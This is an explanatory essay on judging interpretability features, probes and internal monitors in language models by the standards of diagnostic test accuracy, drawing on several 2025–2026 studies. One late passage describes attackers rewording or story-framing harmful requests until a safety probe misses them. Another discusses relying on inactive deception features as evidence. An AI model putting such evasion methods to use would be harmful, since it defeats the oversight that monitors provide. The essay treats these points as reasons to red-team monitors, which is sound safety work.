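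Low accuracy alone is no evidence that a unit is useless, but accuracy can be studied even for something nobody designed as a test. *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, for example, evaluates a person's age as a test for heart disease. It measures what share of people who later had a heart attack or similar event were above a cut-off age, and what share of everyone else were. Doctors are also used to markers that are weak by themselves, since most diagnoses combine several measurements, according to *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*. A researcher who thinks a unit belongs to a distributed code can test the accuracy of the whole group of units, or ablate the group.

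Ablation can miss a unit's contribution if another unit carries the same information, because removing either one alone may not hurt performance. The result also depends on what replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation hurt performance more than setting them to zero.

### Accurate probes and uncorrected errors

A probe can be very accurate even if the network does not use the information the probe reads. The probe may also be detecting something merely correlated with the concept, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

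In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases. A doctor had written half of them, and the rest were real messages from an American public insurance programme. Doctors agreed that 144 of the cases described a hazard requiring action. The model recommended what to do in each case, and the researchers searched its answers for keywords to determine whether it had recognised a hazard.

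The model's answers correctly flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1% (95% interval 37.1% to 53.4%), with a specificity of 84.4% (79.5% to 88.3%). A linear probe on the model's 23rd layer separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982 (0.968 to 0.993). The researchers then tried to correct the model's misses using its internal activations, and tried the same with Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

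| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing concepts related to the hazard | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 hazard-related SAE features at a high value | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 22 towards its average on detected hazards | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
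| The same at layer 23, with a stronger shift | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected only 24% of the misses (16% to 35%), and the researchers calculated its direction from the same hazards they tested it on.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but they get that figure by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which is a different quantity. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy, which was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe's sensitivity would be 90%. The model's own sensitivity was probably above 45%, because the keyword search overlooked some answers that recommended urgent action. A refined search put it at 72.9%. On these figures the gap is at least 17 points, which is still substantial.

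The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. The doctor wrote 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless cases, so a probe that recognised only the doctor's style would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Style can't fully explain the result, because the probe's AUROC on the doctor's own cases would be about 0.92 even if every pair it ranked wrongly came from those cases. On the real messages, which contained only 12 hazards, the AUROC could be as low as 0.7.

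Correcting the SAE features changed no hazard answers in either direction, but this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The intervention may only have been too weak to have an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned for this possibility by including a check that steered a model towards a different answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

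In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe detects. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and studied a probe for truth on its activations. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

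Some of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12% versus 9%. The small overlap between the lists isn't affected by this selection, and it means that a probe's weights are a poor guide to the features that matter most for the answer.

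Detecting a concept and producing it also tend to involve different SAE features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features in early layers mostly reflect the words that activate them, while features in later layers are more likely to affect the output predictably. Few features do both. One feature activated strongly on the word "primary", but increasing its activation either had no clear effect or made the model repeat "school". Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

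A medical marker doesn't have to cause the disease it detects. PSA can reveal prostate cancer, but lowering a man's PSA wouldn't cure him. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person, and for that purpose only its accuracy matters. Whether such a monitor does any good is a separate question, as it is for medical tests. The *College of Radiology, Academy of Medicine of Malaysia position* (2008) considers a screening test effective only if it reduces deaths from the disease.

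### Categories without a name

A tumour exists whether or not anyone tests for it, but the concept that a unit is supposed to detect may be only a researcher's guess. If the butterfly unit is active on moths and orange flowers, it may be responding to a pattern that butterflies, moths and some petals share, for which English has no word. The 30 "false alarms" on moths and flowers would then be the result of a wrong label rather than a faulty unit.

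Human concepts may not precisely describe what a network's units detect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found five features in one layer of a language model that all broadly refer to coffee, so "coffee" can't precisely describe each one. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) says that models probably use different concepts from people, which would make human descriptions worse at predicting activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) expect that some structure in models will require new words.

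Even a good description of what activates a feature may leave out what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described 215 SAE features twice, once by the texts that activate them and once by the words that become more likely when someone raises the feature's activation. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the features. One feature responds to mentions of tourism and makes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia, more likely. "Tourism" and "destinations" are both defensible labels for it, but the same activation could count as a false positive under one label and a true positive under the other.

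Diseases are less fixed than the objection assumes. Doctors once recognised type 1 diabetes by its symptoms and high blood sugar, but they now also diagnose an early stage, before any symptoms, from several antibodies in the blood. A person with the antibodies and normal blood sugar would once have been a false positive and is now a true positive. *Implementation Strategies for Web-Based Apps for Screening* cites research in which PSA testing for prostate cancer led to overdiagnosis in up to 40% of patients (presumably of those found to have cancer, since most men screened have none). These men had real cancers that would never have harmed them, so whether the test was right depends on whether such cancers count as the disease.

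Doctors don't define a disease by a test result alone, though. They accepted the early stage of diabetes because people with several of the antibodies usually go on to develop the illness, which is evidence from outside the blood test. If researchers redefined the butterfly unit's concept as "whatever activates the unit", its sensitivity and PPV would both be 100%, but the claim would be empty. A new description has to predict the unit's activations on inputs that weren't used to write it.

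Liu and colleagues' system shows how researchers can revise a label and still measure how well it fits. An AI agent proposes a description of a feature, writes some texts that fit it and others that nearly do, and checks which ones activate the feature. The score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity on the first group and specificity on the second. The agent then revises the description for up to ten rounds. On 100 features, the average score rose from 82% to 91%, though part of the gain may come from keeping the best of several attempts.

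A category can serve as a reference standard even if it has no name. Researchers could show people examples from inside and outside the category, then ask them to sort new inputs without seeing the unit's activations. If people can do this reliably, the category is real enough to test the unit against. Joshi and colleagues mention such a case from chess, in which grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a program. If nobody can learn the category from examples, the unit may still matter to the network, but there is no basis yet for saying what it detects.

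### Discovery and detection

Much interpretability research is exploratory. A researcher who browses thousands of features for ideas can't run a blinded study on each, and requiring that would stop the work before it produced anything worth testing.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distinction explains why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have disappointed in some uses and succeeded in others. Detection and steering start with a known concept, and simpler methods usually do better. For example, SAE features added no predictive power over ordinary probes in a comparison across 113 classification tasks. In discovery, the goal is to find the concept. A researcher might use an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more readers, then test it by labeling headlines for that theme directly and comparing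 their readership. The conclusion then doesn't depend on the original SAE feature, even if that feature missed half the protest headlines. Peng and colleagues point out that the same unreliability directly harms detection.

This is a good argument, and medicine follows the same order. Researchers first look for a substance whose level differs between ill and healthy people, and many candidates fail. Only the few that remain are studied for accuracy in doubtful cases, and even fewer go on to trials of whether testing helps patients. Researchers are not expected to produce a two-by-two table at the first step. Problems arise when a result from that step is given a name, such as "detector", that should be reserved for a later one.

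Exploration can also depend on accuracy without anyone noticing. Peng and colleagues describe a study of a language model that was writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. That inference needs a high PPV. If the feature were active on all animals, it would be much weaker evidence of a plan. (The study confirmed the finding with interventions.)

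Sensitivity matters when someone draws a conclusion from a feature's inactivity. Suppose a safety team reports that no feature for deception was active while a model carried out a task. The report is reassuring only if those features rarely miss deception, and absorption alone could make one of them inactive when it should be active.

### No single population of inputs

The maker of a blood test can say whom it is for, but a general-purpose language model receives poems, tax questions and computer code in dozens of languages, and next year's requests will differ from this year's. A unit inside the model has no intended population, so it has no natural base rate or spectrum of cases. A critic could conclude that its measured accuracy merely reflects the inputs the researcher chose.

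A blood test doesn't have a single accuracy either. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* contrasts two uses of the same test. A positive result is usually right in people with classic symptoms, but false positives outnumber true ones in screening for a disease that affects three people in 1,000. Doctors therefore say which group an accuracy applies to, and researchers can do the same by making a testable claim about a specific set of inputs, such as English requests for help with code. A claim about every possible input can't be tested because it doesn't specify a population, which is a reason not to make it.

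A developer who needs broader coverage can claim a minimum sensitivity instead of an average, such as at least 80% on each of twelve kinds of request. This takes more data, because estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points requires 62 positives for each kind, or 744 in total. Showing that no kind falls below 80% would take even more unless the true sensitivities were well above 80%.

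The comparison fails when people try to evade the unit. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword the request until a probe misses it, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the scanner. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed far more attacks once a language model had rewritten them as stories, and a random sample of past requests could not have predicted how many. Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison, because athletes have a motive to beat the test. A developer who relies on a monitor against attackers has to pay skilled people to try to get past it, and report how often they succeed and how much effort it takes.

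### Five claims and the evidence for each

Most of these disputes come from a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort claims and evidence into levels. Observing activations can establish an association, but a claim that a unit affects the output requires an intervention. A claim about what would have happened on one particular input requires even stronger evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by convention.

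The table separates five claims about the butterfly unit. An alarm needs both a detector and someone to act on it. The World Health Organization's 1968 criteria for screening, reproduced in *Screening for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, likewise require an available treatment and an agreed policy on whom to treat. They also describe screening as a continuing process, which also fits a monitor inside a model that its developer keeps updating.

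| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "This unit may have something to do with butterflies" | Examples that activate the unit, and the number of units examined |
| Description | "'Butterfly' fits this unit better than 'insect' or 'orange'" | A comparison of the descriptions on fresh inputs, including inputs on which the unit is inactive |
| Detector | "This unit detects butterflies in these photographs" | Sensitivity and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed in advance, with independent labels and a stated mix of easy and hard cases |
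| Alarm | "We can rely on this unit to alert us to butterflies" | Everything for a detector, plus the PPV and number of false alarms in real use, attempts at evasion where anyone has a motive, a plan for responding, and new checks after each update |
| Causal part | "The network uses this unit to recognise butterflies" | Interventions on the unit, with random units for comparison, results for each class, and a check that the intervention can change the output |

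The last row doesn't depend on the ones above it. When Anthropic increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model, the chatbot brought the bridge into its answers. This is good evidence that the feature can influence the output, but it is still unknown how often the feature misses a mention of the bridge. The triage probe's accuracy on the 400 cases is well documented, but nobody has established that the model uses the information the probe reads.
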